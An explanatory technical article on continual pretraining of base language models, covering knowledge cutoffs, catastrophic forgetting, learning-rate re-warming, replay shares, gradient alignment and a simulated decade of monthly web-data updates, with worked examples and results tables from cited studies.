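# Continual Learning and Incremental Updating of Base Language Models

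## Why language models go out of date and what it takes to update them

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its developers train it at great expense on a fixed collection of documents, so it does not learn about later changes, such as a new government, a company merger or the removal of a function from a programming library. Continual learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to add to a trained network over time, offers a possible remedy, which is to train the existing model further on newer text. The alternative is to retrain from scratch, starting a new model from random weights and training it on the old and new text together. Retraining gives dependable results but costs much more than further training. The risk of further training is catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of abilities or knowledge that the model had before.

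### How developers train a base model

Training text reaches the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A million tokens hold roughly 555,000 words, according to *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Anthropic's documentation page for one of its models. The network consists of parameters, or weights, which are adjustable numbers, usually billions of them, that turn a run of preceding tokens into a probability for every possible next token. In pretraining, a program takes a stretch of text, compares the network's probabilities with the token that actually came next, and shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. The learning rate sets the size of the shift. Over trillions of tokens, this procedure stores grammar, facts and a good deal of skill in the weights, but no single fact has its own separate place there.

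Pretraining works by driving down a quantity called the loss. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning for language models, write it as

loss = −(1/T) · Σ ln P(token t | tokens 1 to t − 1)

where T is the number of tokens in the text and the sum runs over all of them. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, about 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here 4, and it has a plain reading: the model does as well as a blind guess among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better on both. Since researchers can compute perplexity on old text as easily as on new, it gives them a quick gauge of what an update gained and what it damaged.

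During training, developers periodically save a checkpoint, a copy of all the model's weights at that moment. Training can resume from any checkpoint, which makes updating possible.

How much text a model needs depends on its size. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, to find out how to split a fixed computing budget between a larger model and more text. They found that a model with twice the parameters should get twice the tokens. They used this rule to build Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. It outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size trained with the same computing budget. Other researchers later questioned the statistics behind the rule. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal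 Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the original parameter counts could be interpreted in three ways, which differed by up to 15.2%, but that the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter under all three.

Twenty tokens per parameter is the best ratio only if training is the only cost. A company that will serve a model to many users saves money by training a smaller model for much longer. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calculates as about 1,875 tokens per parameter. That is not unusual now. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) collected published figures for 257 base models and found a median of 1,040 tokens per parameter for dense models (those that use every parameter for every token) with 1 to 10 billion parameters. The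 typical small model has therefore been trained on about fifty times as many tokens per parameter as the twenty-to-one ratio calls for.

Many developers follow pretraining with mid-training, a shorter stage that keeps the next-token objective but uses a more selective mix of data, often heavy in mathematics, code and long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text well but, as Chen and colleagues note, does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Developers teach it these skills in post-training, using worked examples, human preferences and reinforcement learning to turn it into an assistant. Continued pretraining starts from the base model, before post-training, and resumes next-token training on new text.

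Because post-training comes after base training, whoever updates a base model must then repeat the post-training or find a way to carry it over. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty among firms that have tuned somebody else's model for medicine or law. Such a firm can stay on the old model and accept its limits, or move to the new one and rebuild the specialist abilities.

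### What a knowledge cutoff means

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training data ends. This date falls some time before release, so even a new model is out of date. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026 for a model that reached the European market on 3 September, four months later. A model may also have more than one cutoff date. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, reports that the web crawl ended around May and that the latest data of any kind arrived on 6 August. Anthropic publishes both a training data cutoff and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", which it defines as the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable.

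A model's knowledge can thin out long before its official cutoff. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) measured this from outside the model. They took 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023, and computed each model's perplexity on every version. They call the month with the lowest perplexity, whose text the model matches best, the effective cutoff. For models trained on the Pile, an open dataset with a Wikipedia copy from March 2020, the effective cutoff was March 2020. The RedPajama models had a 2023 copy of Wikipedia in their training data, but the models best matched the 2019 versions of the articles.

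Because the training data was open, Cheng and colleagues could look for the reason. They found that new collections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, contained a good deal of old text, including old copies of Wikipedia on other sites. The filters that remove duplicates also missed near-identical versions. Training or updating a model on a newer crawl therefore does not by itself make the model current.

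*LLMLagBench* (2025) tests a model on dated events to find the point where its knowledge falls away. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, it placed that point at September 2023, ten months before the declared cutoff of July 2024. When asked for its cutoff, the model gave September 2021.

Users get little warning when a model's answer is out of date. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 3,511 dated questions about office-holders, coaches and owners. Llama 2, with a training cutoff in September 2022, named Wolf, the former governor of Pennsylvania, as governor in 2024, when Shapiro held the office. Asked who coached the football club NK Lokomotiva in 2026, it gave a name that appears nowhere in the club's record. It stated the outdated answer and the invented one with the same fluency. Detection methods that rely on a model's uncertainty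 did no better than chance at finding facts that had changed since training. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity scored 0.83 to 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, so that activity contains information about changed facts that the models' confidence does not reflect.

### What an update may have to do

The easiest case to describe is a new fact that doesn't replace an older one, such as an election held after the training cutoff. It is hard to get the model to learn the fact from what may be only a few mentions, and to do so without disturbing anything else it has learned. A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and use retrieval, where the system looks the fact up in a document when someone asks.

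Changed facts are harder because the old version has usually had years to accumulate mentions, which the update has to outweigh. Overwriting the old version would also be wrong, since most superseded facts remain true of their own time. In an example from *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026), a model asked what year the Tokyo Olympics were scheduled for as of 2019 should answer 2020, even though the organisers later moved them to 2021. Elbadry and colleagues therefore treat a fact as a sequence of holders, each with a start and an end date, and an update should add an entry to the sequence. Models do not keep such sequences well. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), accuracy on questions about what earlier versions of medical guidelines had recommended was only 25% to 54% of accuracy on questions about the current versions.

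To handle a new language or domain, such as Hungarian or case law, a model must learn vocabulary, style and ways of reasoning as well as facts. This takes billions of tokens of text unlike the original training mix, and training on that much unfamiliar text changes the weights substantially. According to Chen and colleagues, the main risk is to the model's general ability. A test confined to the new domain would not reveal this damage.

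### Catastrophic forgetting, from 1989 to language models

The problem predates language models by decades. Early neural network researchers assumed that training on new material would only mildly harm what a network had already learned. In *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) trace this assumption to a 1986 conjecture by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues that the many small weight changes would mostly cancel out.

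In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen used primary-school arithmetic to test how learning new sums affects a network's memory of old ones. They trained a small network on the 17 sums that involve adding one until it got them all right, then trained it on the 17 sums that involve adding two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that within one to five rounds of practice on the twos, correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more rounds they were at 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network got none right. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget some of the first, but gradually. The effect is called "catastrophic" because of this contrast with human memory.

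French explains this geometrically. The network's weights together define a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Learning the ones moves the network to a point where it answers the ones correctly. Training on the twos then moves it to a point that suits the twos, and nothing keeps it near a region that still suits the ones. This happens because all the facts share the same weights, which is also why such networks generalise so well.

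A designer therefore has to balance two conflicting demands, stability and plasticity. Stability is how well a model keeps what it knew while learning something else, and plasticity is how readily it learns from new data. A frozen model has perfect stability and no plasticity, while a model trained heavily on only new text is nearly the opposite. Much of continual learning is a search for better trade-offs between the two, which involves more than preventing forgetting. Jiang and colleagues list loss of plasticity, a growing inability to absorb new material after many rounds of updates, among the main long-term problems for industry.

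Replay, also called rehearsal, is the oldest and still the most common remedy for forgetting. It mixes some of the old data into the training on new data. Every version that researchers had tried by 1999 made forgetting less severe. Replay requires access to the old data or a substitute for it, and how much to mix in has to be determined by experiment. Other methods penalise changes to weights that seem important for old knowledge, or store new knowledge in separate parameters.

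It is not clear how far the 1989 result applies to language models. The network in that study knew almost nothing beyond one set of sums when it started on the next, whereas a base model has already had an enormous amount of training. By 1993 McRae and Hetherington had found that catastrophic interference disappeared when a network was first trained on a random sample from a well-structured domain and then learned more of that domain. According to the summary in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), more recent studies find that pretraining reduces forgetting but does not eliminate it. The data also differ, since adding one and adding two are nearly separate tasks, while this year's web pages overlap heavily with last year's. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) attributes much of the field's pessimism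 to the assumption that data streams are separate.

Some apparent forgetting may also be incomplete. French mentions networks that failed every test on their old material and then relearned it very quickly, so some trace must have survived. In *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for such traces in language models that learned between 5 and 15 classification tasks in a row. They measured stability as the average change in score on each earlier task, from just after the model learned it to the end of the sequence. They measured plasticity as the rise in score on a task from just before to just after training on it. They applied both measures to the model's answers and to its internal features, leaving out the output layer that turns features into answers.

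The models' answers suggested severe forgetting, but their features had drifted much less. Kim and colleagues then retrained only the output layer. This closed 96% to 99% of the gap to a model trained on all tasks at once for methods with replay or a similar safeguard, and about three quarters of it for plain sequential training. So a good part of the loss came from how the output layer used the features. But the retraining needed examples of the tasks, and without it a deployed model would still give wrong answers. Feature stability and plasticity were negatively correlated in all 150 combinations of model, clustering method and metric, with an average correlation of −0.74, confirming the trade-off between them. The experiments used classification tasks and small and mid-sized models, so continued pretraining on general text may behave differently.

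### Interference and capacity in a model with two weights

A model small enough to solve by hand shows why replay works and where it fails. Its output is y = w1·x1 + w2·x2, and a "fact" is a pair of inputs with its correct answer. Old fact A is (1,1) → 2, which the model gets right because its weights start at w1 = w2 = 1. New fact B is (1,0) → 2, but the model gives 1.

When the model trains on B alone, w1 rises from 1 to 2, while w2 stays the same because B's second input is zero and w2 therefore doesn't affect the error. At (2, 1) the model has learned B, but A also depends on w1, and its output is now 3. A smaller learning rate only slows the damage. Halfway, at (1.5, 1), the output for B is still too low by 0.5 and the output for A is already too high by 0.5, so each gain in plasticity brings an equal loss of stability. Freezing w1 would protect A completely but make B impossible to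 learn.

Replaying A means alternating full corrections for the two facts. Correcting B moves the weights to (2, 1). The output for A is then too high by 1, and since both of A's inputs are 1, correcting it subtracts 0.5 from each weight, giving (1.5, 0.5). Correcting B again raises w1 to 2, and correcting A again gives (1.75, 0.25). The steps shrink as the weights approach (2, 0), which fits both facts exactly. Training on B alone never reaches this solution, though it was available from the start. This kind of damage is called interference. Training on new data changes shared weights that old answers rely on, even though other weights would fit both the old and new data.

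We then add another old fact, C, which is (0,1) → 1. The starting weights also fit this fact. A requires w1 + w2 = 2, B requires w1 = 2, and C requires w2 = 1, so no pair of weights fits all three. The pair with the smallest total squared error is (5/3, 2/3), which misses each fact by 1/3.

| Training data | Weights | A (correct: 2) | B (correct: 2) | C (correct: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
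| B only | (2, 1) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| A and B | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A, B and C | (5/3, 2/3) | 7/3 | 5/3 | 2/3 |

More replay cannot improve on the last row, because the model lacks the capacity to fit all three facts. With a third weight, in an extra term w3·x1·x2, it could fit them all using the weights (2, 1, −1). The third row also shows that replay protects only what the replayed data covers, since replaying A without C rescues A but ruins C.

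A changed fact differs from all of these. Suppose the old data had contained (1,0) → 1, and B is its replacement. Replaying the old version alongside B would then teach the model to output 1.5, which was never the answer. Extra weights would not help, because the same input has two targets. The data would need something to tell the versions apart, such as a date.

Classic forgetting in larger networks is also mostly interference. As evidence, van de Ven and colleagues point out that a network that forgets one task while learning another can learn both when the examples are interleaved. Language models have far more weights than any of these networks but also far more to store, and researchers have tried to measure how much they can hold.

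### What retraining costs

If interleaving old and new data prevents interference, the safest update is to train a new model on all the data, but this requires more training each round. Suppose each round adds D new tokens. Retraining from scratch processes D tokens in the first round, 2D in the second and so on, for a total of D·n(n+1)/2 over n rounds. Continuing from the latest checkpoint processes D tokens each round, for a total of D·n. After five rounds, retraining has processed 15D tokens and continuing has processed 5D. The ratio between the two totals, (n+1)/2, grows with the number of rounds.

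For a model of a given size, training compute rises in proportion to the number of tokens, so token counts are a fair measure of it here. The usual estimate, which *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also uses, is six arithmetic operations per parameter per token.

If anything, the formula understates the extra training that retraining requires, because it assumes the first round of data is no larger than later ones. Llama 3 8B, for example, was trained on 15 trillion tokens. If it were updated with 100 billion new tokens each month, a year of monthly retraining from scratch would process about 188 trillion tokens. Continuing to train the existing model would process 1.2 trillion, less than a hundredth as much.

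Replaying old text reduces the compute saved by continued training. If half of each round's text is old, continued training processes 2D·n of text, or 10D over five rounds. If each round replays all earlier text, it processes as much as retraining does. Replay is therefore worthwhile only when a modest sample of the old data works as well as all of it.

Large developers still train new models from scratch despite the cost. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, which was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, as neither a modification nor a fine-tune of an earlier model. According to van de Ven and colleagues, companies tend to retrain on all their data at intervals because continuing to train an existing network often gives unsatisfactory results, even when the old data is included. A new run also lets a developer change the architecture and clean up the data, neither of which is easy with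 an existing model.

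## Restarting training on new data: learning rates and replay

Continued training often disappoints partly because pretraining ends at a low learning rate, and a model that resumes at that rate learns new text slowly. Raising the rate speeds up learning but makes the model forget some of what it already knows. Most recipes for continued pretraining therefore combine a learning rate schedule with replay of old text.

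### Why a finished model is hard to restart

Developers vary the learning rate during pretraining according to a schedule. In the warm-up phase, the rate climbs in a straight line from zero to its peak, usually within the first 1% of the data. It then falls along half a cosine wave:

rate = minimum + ½ · (peak − minimum) · (1 + cos(π·s))

where s runs from 0 at the start of the decay to 1 at the end. With a peak of 0.0003 and a minimum of 0.00003, the rate is 0.000165 halfway through. The developers of GPT-3, Llama and Chinchilla all used this schedule and ended at a tenth of the peak rate, as Gupta, Thérien and colleagues (2023) note in *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*. Large steps make quick progress early on, but they keep the weights jumping around any good solution. Small steps let the model settle into one.

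A developer with new text can leave the learning rate at its minimum, a tenth of its peak, or re-warm it, which means raising it and letting it decay again. Some earlier work on continual learning suggested lowering the rate a little more with every new dataset to limit forgetting. Gupta and colleagues point out that over many updates the rate would become too small for the model to learn anything.

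### What re-warming gains and what it damages

Gupta and colleagues ran their experiments without replay to isolate the effect of the learning rate. They started from Pythia 410M, an open model with 410 million parameters, already trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile. They continued its training on 297 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer English collection that draws on similar sources and leaves out most duplicates.

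The length of the second warm-up hardly mattered. After 50 billion tokens, models that had warmed up over 0.5%, 1% or 2% of the data had nearly the same loss. A model that started at the full learning rate had a spike in loss but soon caught up with the others. The peak learning rate mattered more. Gupta and colleagues tried peaks of half, equal to and twice the original. Higher peaks lowered the final loss on the new data, SlimPajama, but raised it on the old data, the Pile, so the choice of peak is a trade-off between plasticity and stability.

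Keeping the learning rate constant gave the best results on SlimPajama for the first 100 billion tokens, so a short update may not need re-warming. By 200 billion tokens, the constant-rate model had fallen behind one trained from random weights on SlimPajama alone, and every re-warmed model finished ahead of both. However, the model trained from random weights was not trained on the Pile, so beating it is easier than matching a model retrained on both datasets.

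Gupta and colleagues then re-warmed the model on the Pile itself, so the data did not change. The loss on the Pile still rose, and it did not recover within the 50 billion tokens of the test. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, by a largely overlapping team (Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues, 2024), measured this effect. At the original peak learning rate, the loss on the Pile rose by up to 0.1 when training continued on the Pile and by up to 0.35 when it moved to SlimPajama. Doubling the peak raised these figures to 0.2 and 0.45. So a substantial part of the early damage comes from the larger steps, regardless of the data.

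Starting from an earlier checkpoint, saved before the model had fully converged, did not help it learn SlimPajama. Gupta and colleagues conclude that this model had not lost its plasticity during pretraining.

### Adding replay

Ibrahim and colleagues combined re-warming with replay and compared the result with retraining from scratch. They first trained a model with 405 million parameters on 300 billion tokens of the Pile. For a mild change of data, they continued training on 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, and for a strong one, on 200 billion tokens of German web text. Retraining from scratch took 600 billion tokens in the mild case and 500 billion in the strong one. Each replayed token replaced a new one, so the replay share did not change the compute needed for an update.

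Before any update, the loss on the Pile was 2.17. The final losses were as follows.

| Share of old text | Pile, after SlimPajama | SlimPajama | Pile, after German | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.44 | 2.50 | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.26 | 2.50 | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.21 | 2.51 | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| 25% | not tested | not tested | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.16 | 2.54 | 2.24 | 1.22 |
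| Retrained from scratch | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.26 | 1.25 |

Training on German without replay raised perplexity on the Pile from about 9 to 35. Replacing just 1% of the German text with old text prevented more than half of the rise in loss. Further increases in the share of old text helped less on the Pile and hurt more on German. Going from 10% to 25% lowered the loss on the Pile by 0.13 and raised the loss on German by 0.03, while going from 25% to 50% lowered the Pile loss by another 0.09 and raised the German loss by another 0.06.

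Ibrahim and colleagues chose 5% replay for the mild change, to SlimPajama, and 25% for the strong one, to German. Averaged over old and new text, the model updated on SlimPajama had a loss of 2.37, against 2.35 for retraining. The model updated on German had the same average loss as the retrained one, 1.75, but was better at German and worse on the Pile. For a developer who already had the first model, the SlimPajama update took half as many tokens as retraining, and the German update took 40% as many.

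The team repeated the mild change with a model of about 10 billion parameters. The updated model had an average loss of 1.89 and an average score of 47.7 over 13 tests, compared with 1.87 and 48.0 for the retrained model. But on one of these tests, MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions where guessing would score 25%, the updated model scored 28.8% and the retrained one 37.8%. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that limited training data caused this, and they cite another team that later used their recipe and saw MMLU scores improve. However, both models had processed 600 billion tokens in total, so a shortage of data does not by itself explain why only one of them scored well above chance. Each model was trained only once, so the gap could be partly luck, but it is still a reason not to assume that models with similar average loss are equally capable.

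The order of the data also matters. Ibrahim and colleagues got poor results when they split SlimPajama by source and trained on one source after another, so they advise updating a general model on a mixture of domains. Developers have since used the recipe on a larger scale. DeepSeek continued training its DeepSeek-V2 model on 6 trillion tokens with 30% replay. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, the model became much better at writing code and kept most of its ability in ordinary language.

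### Schedules with no fixed end

A cosine schedule also requires the developer to choose the total number of training tokens in advance. To avoid both this requirement and re-warming, Ibrahim and colleagues tested "infinite learning rate schedules". After a single warm-up, the rate falls to a moderate level and stays there as long as new data keeps arriving. To produce a model for release, the developer lowers the rate quickly in a short final phase. The next update starts from the checkpoint saved just before that phase, so the rate never has to rise again.

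On 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a 405-million-parameter model trained this way reached about the same loss as one trained with a cosine schedule. The schedules also performed alike when the team split the data into three parts of 100 billion tokens and treated them as successive updates. But all three parts came from the same source, so the model had little to forget. *Beyond Cosine Decay* (2025) extended the tests to data that does change between updates, and found the alternative schedules more robust than cosine decay.

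DeepSeek used the same idea when it started its code update from a checkpoint saved before the learning rate had decayed. Anyone who has only a model's final weights must still choose between a low learning rate and re-warming it.

Many developers switch to more carefully selected text during the final learning rate decay. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) points out that nobody has established whether this pairing is best.

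### What replay costs compared with a larger model

Suppose a share r of the text in an update is old. If the update processes N tokens, then (1 − r)·N of them are new. To get through D new tokens, the developer must therefore process

N = D / (1 − r)

tokens in total. A 5% share costs 1.05D, a 25% share 1.33D and a 50% share 2D. Ibrahim and colleagues kept N fixed and accepted less new text, so their German model with 25% replay processed 150 billion German tokens instead of 200 billion. Compared with retraining, the extra cost is small. In the earlier example of monthly updates to Llama 3 8B, 25% replay would raise the year's total from 1.2 to 1.6 trillion tokens, still less than a hundredth of what retraining takes.

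The extra compute could also be used to train a larger model, which would forget less and learn more. Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2026) compared the two uses in *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*. They trained Llama-type models with 99 million, 560 million, 1.1 billion and 5.7 billion parameters on 100 billion new tokens each of English, French and German, in that order, and kept the old text on disk for replay.

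With 50% replay, the 560-million-parameter model needs about as much training compute as the 1.1-billion-parameter model without replay. Its final loss, averaged over the three languages, was 2.29, against 2.50 for the larger model, and it takes about half as much compute to run. With 25% replay, its loss was 2.40, still lower than the larger model's, for about two thirds of the training compute. From curves fitted across the four model sizes, Abbes and colleagues conclude that 25% replay is a better use of compute than a larger model, but that increasing replay to 50% is not. The conclusion about 50% replay holds mainly for larger models. The 560-million model with 50% replay matched the 1.1-billion model with 25%, using about a quarter less training compute.

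Only part of the benefit came from reduced forgetting. In the 5.7-billion-parameter model, the loss on English directly after the English stage was 1.90 without replay and 1.20 with 25% replay, although the model had not yet trained on another language. Over the next two stages, the loss rose by 0.10 in both cases. The published algorithm adds each example to the replay store as soon as the model has trained on it, so replay during the first stage was probably just extra practice on English. In the 1.1-billion-parameter model, replay did reduce forgetting, cutting the later rise in English loss from 0.70 to 0.28. These comparisons therefore overstate how much replay reduces forgetting, especially at the largest size. The experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues avoid this problem because they used the same starting model and number of training tokens with and without replay.

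### Aligning gradients

Abbes and colleagues also tested a way to reduce interference that takes less compute. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, that gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training moves the weights the opposite way. To find out whether learning one example will harm another, researchers compute the dot product of the two gradients by multiplying them weight by weight and adding up the results. A small step that lowers the loss on one example also lowers it on the other if the dot product is positive, but raises it if the dot product is negative.

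The two-weight model from the discussion of interference gives an example of a negative dot product. Halfway through learning new fact B, the error is −0.5 for B and 0.5 for old fact A. With half the squared error as the loss, each gradient is the error times the inputs, which gives (−0.5, 0) for B and (0.5, 0.5) for A. Their dot product is −0.25, so another step towards learning B increases the error on A.

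Gradient alignment steers training towards weights where such conflicts are rarer. Some methods do this by blocking the part of an update that conflicts with old examples, which means computing extra gradients. Abbes and colleagues instead used Reptile, a procedure from 2018. The model trains normally for 500 batches, and the program then moves the weights back so that they keep only a tenth of the distance they have covered:

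new weights = old weights + 0.1 · (weights after 500 batches − old weights)

"On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms" showed that, for small learning rates, Reptile approximately minimises the losses on the batches minus a multiple of the dot products between their gradients. It therefore favours weights at which the gradients of different batches point in similar directions. When the batches contain both old and new text, a step that lowers the loss on one then tends to lower it on the other.

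Reptile adds negligible computation. Without replay, it reduced the 1.1-billion model's average final loss from 2.50 to 2.37, a smaller drop than replay alone achieved. Combined with 25% replay, it lowered the loss from 2.29 to 2.18 in that model and from 1.08 to 0.91 in the 5.7-billion one. With replay, the average loss measured directly after each stage also fell, so heavily shortening the steps does not seem to have slowed the learning of new languages. In a longer run with Arabic and Japanese added, the model trained with Reptile alone forgot much more, while the one trained with Reptile and 50% replay held up well. Abbes and colleagues did not measure how well the models retained particular facts.

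### Predicting the right share of old text

Trying many replay shares at full scale would use up the savings from not retraining from scratch. Developers can instead use scaling laws for data mixtures, running a few small or short experiments with different shares, fitting a formula to the losses and using it to choose the share for the real run.

Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *CMR Scaling Law*, define the best mixture as the one with the most new text that still leaves general ability nearly intact. They pretrained four models on 200 billion tokens of Chinese, English and code, then continued on 20 billion tokens that mixed this general text with financial documents. With R as the share of new text, the loss after the full run closely follows

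loss = α·R^s + β

with one set of fitted constants for financial text and another for general text. As R grows, the financial loss falls steadily, while the general loss stays almost flat and then climbs. The formula identifies the shares that raise the general loss by no more than a chosen tolerance, here 0.05.

During an update, the general loss usually rises before it starts to fall again. Gu and colleagues fit a second formula to this curve to estimate when the fall begins. For a share of new text to be acceptable, the fall must also begin within the training budget. They call the largest acceptable share the critical mixture ratio. It follows a power law in the number of training tokens, so researchers can use short runs to predict it for longer ones.

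For 20 billion tokens, the predicted ratio of new text was 29.8% for a model with 460 million parameters and 47.8% for one with 3.1 billion, the rest being old text. For scientific papers, which already made up about a tenth of the pretraining data, the smallest model could use 36.7% new text. Larger models, longer updates and more familiar domains therefore need less replay.

These shares of old text are far higher than the 5% and 25% that Ibrahim and colleagues chose. One reason is that Gu and colleagues require the general loss to be falling again by the end of the run, while Ibrahim and colleagues accepted some lasting damage in return for better results on the new text. Ibrahim and colleagues' updates were also at least ten times as long, which allows more new text according to Gu and colleagues' law. Meeting the stricter criterion can require much more training, since an update at 70.2%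 replay uses about 3.4 tokens in total for every new token.

*D-CPT Law* (2024) gives the loss as a function of model size, number of tokens and mixture ratio. Gu and colleagues object that it is used to minimise loss on the new domain without limiting the damage to general performance. *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models* (2025) models the whole loss curve by adding the effects of the data change and the learning rate decay. More replay weakens the effect of the data change and alters the effect of the decay. Knowing this could help a developer judge whether a rise in general loss midway through a run is temporary.

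Trial runs are still needed. Gu and colleagues tested two domains and models of up to 3.1 billion parameters, measured only loss, and could not yet use a small model to predict the ratio for a large one.

### Choosing replay during training

A fixed share has the further weakness that forgetting is uneven. Some old text needs little protection, and at the start of an update none of it does, because the model has not yet forgotten anything. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, let old and new passages compete for places in each training batch. They score them as follows:

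score of a new passage = current loss − loss of a specialist model

score of an old passage = current loss − loss of the original model

The specialist is a copy of the original model, further trained on only the new text, so the first score estimates how much the model still has to learn from a passage. The second score measures how much the model has forgotten. For every batch, the program draws twice as many passages as it needs, half of them old, and trains on those with the highest scores.

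At the first step, every old passage scores zero and new text fills nearly the whole batch. Replay grows as the model learns the new text and forgets some of the old, and it reached 19% to 32% of the batch towards the end of training. In a German update, the types of web text that the model forgot most were up to 2.1 times as common in the replayed text as in the old data, while mathematics textbooks, which the model retained well, were less common.

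Thede and colleagues tested the method on legal and German text. One of the models was NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-12B, for which they had the original pretraining data. They did not have this data for the open-weight Qwen3.5-9B, so they replayed Nemotron's data instead. The table compares the method with fixed replay shares of a similar size, using the same number of training tokens.

| Model and new text | Replay | Old text | Loss on new text | Rise in loss on old text | Drop in test accuracy |
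|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, legal | Fixed | 20% | 0.970 | 0.082 | 5.5 points |
| Nemotron, legal | On demand | 21% | 0.967 | 0.071 | 4.9 points |
| Nemotron, German | Fixed | 32% | 1.813 | 0.077 | 4.9 points |
| Nemotron, German | On demand | 24% | 1.788 | 0.073 | 5.0 points |
| Qwen, German | Fixed | 17% | 1.796 | 0.035 | 5.2 points |
| Qwen, German | On demand | 16% | 1.790 | 0.028 | 6.1 points |

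Thede and colleagues emphasise that, on legal text, their method cut the rise in Nemotron's old-text loss by 43% compared with 10% fixed replay. Compared with 20% fixed replay, which uses about as much old text as their method, the reduction is 13%. The method's main advantage is that it finds a good balance in one run, without a search over replay shares. For Qwen, the method reduced the loss on the substitute data but protected test scores less well than fixed replay did, especially in reasoning. A lower loss on substitute data doesn't show that a model has retained what it learned from its original data, because the model can also lower that loss by learning the substitute data. Ibrahim and colleagues had suggested using text generated by the old model as another substitute.

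The equal token counts don't account for the compute used to score passages and train the specialist. Computing a loss takes about a third of the work of a full training step, so scoring two passages for every one used adds roughly two thirds to the training compute. Thede and colleagues reduced this overhead by recording the batches chosen for a 4-billion-parameter model and using them to train a 35-billion-parameter model. The larger model performed about as well as one trained with 32% fixed replay. They ran each condition once, so the small differences in the table may not be reliable.

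*When to Review* (2026) adapts a technique for memorising vocabulary in which poorly recalled items come up again sooner. The method grades the model's recall of old text from 0 to 5 based on perplexity. Old text makes up a fixed 20% of the training data, so the grades affect when each passage returns, not the total amount of replay.

### What a few rounds cannot show

Nearly all of these experiments consist of one or two updates, but a model kept current for years might need dozens, and small amounts of forgetting could add up. After the SlimPajama update with 5% replay, the 405-million-parameter model's loss on the Pile was 0.06 above its starting point. If each update did the same damage, ten would raise the loss by 0.6. The increase might instead level off after the first few, but one update isn't enough to tell which would happen.

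Replay also covers a smaller share of each earlier round as rounds accumulate. If old text makes up 25% of the training mix, each update replays an amount equal to a third of the new text. In the second round, all of that can come from the first. By the twenty-first, it is spread over twenty earlier rounds, so only about 1.7% of each is replayed. Choosing passages by how much the model has forgotten them might help, but Thede and colleagues tested only single updates. If the model used as the baseline for measuring forgetting were replaced after every round, the measurement would miss damage from earlier rounds.

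The longest sequence here, the five languages used by Abbes and colleagues, involved one model size and never returned to an earlier language. It therefore could not test how replay handles changed facts in news and web pages. If replay brought back an outdated fact, average loss would barely change.

The best learning rate may also depend on the number of training rounds. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that holding the rate constant could give worse results over enough tokens, and they do not know whether the final decay would still make up the difference when the data changes. Each re-warming adds another disturbance, and in later experiments with monthly web updates, a much lower peak rate worked best.

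## Ten years of web pages, learned one month at a time

Updating a model every month for a decade takes more than a hundred updates, but most experiments include only one or two. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) at Apple and the University of Washington simulated such a decade. They trained language models on 114 dumps of Common Crawl, dated from May 2013 to July 2024, in chronological order. In more than 150 runs, with models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, they compared methods of updating a model against a series of models retrained from scratch about every two years.

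The design follows *TiC-CLIP*, an earlier project in which Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues (2023) collected 12.7 billion dated pairs of images and captions. They used these to update CLIP models, which learn to match a picture with its caption, in seven yearly steps. Monthly steps make the problem harder because each update is short and damage has many more chances to build up.

The smaller of the two budgets for language models is 220 billion tokens. Half goes to the first dump, which stands in for ordinary pretraining. The other 110 billion are split evenly over the remaining 113 months, so each update has about 0.97 billion tokens. The seven models in the retrained series used 1.16 trillion tokens in total, including 220 billion for the last one.

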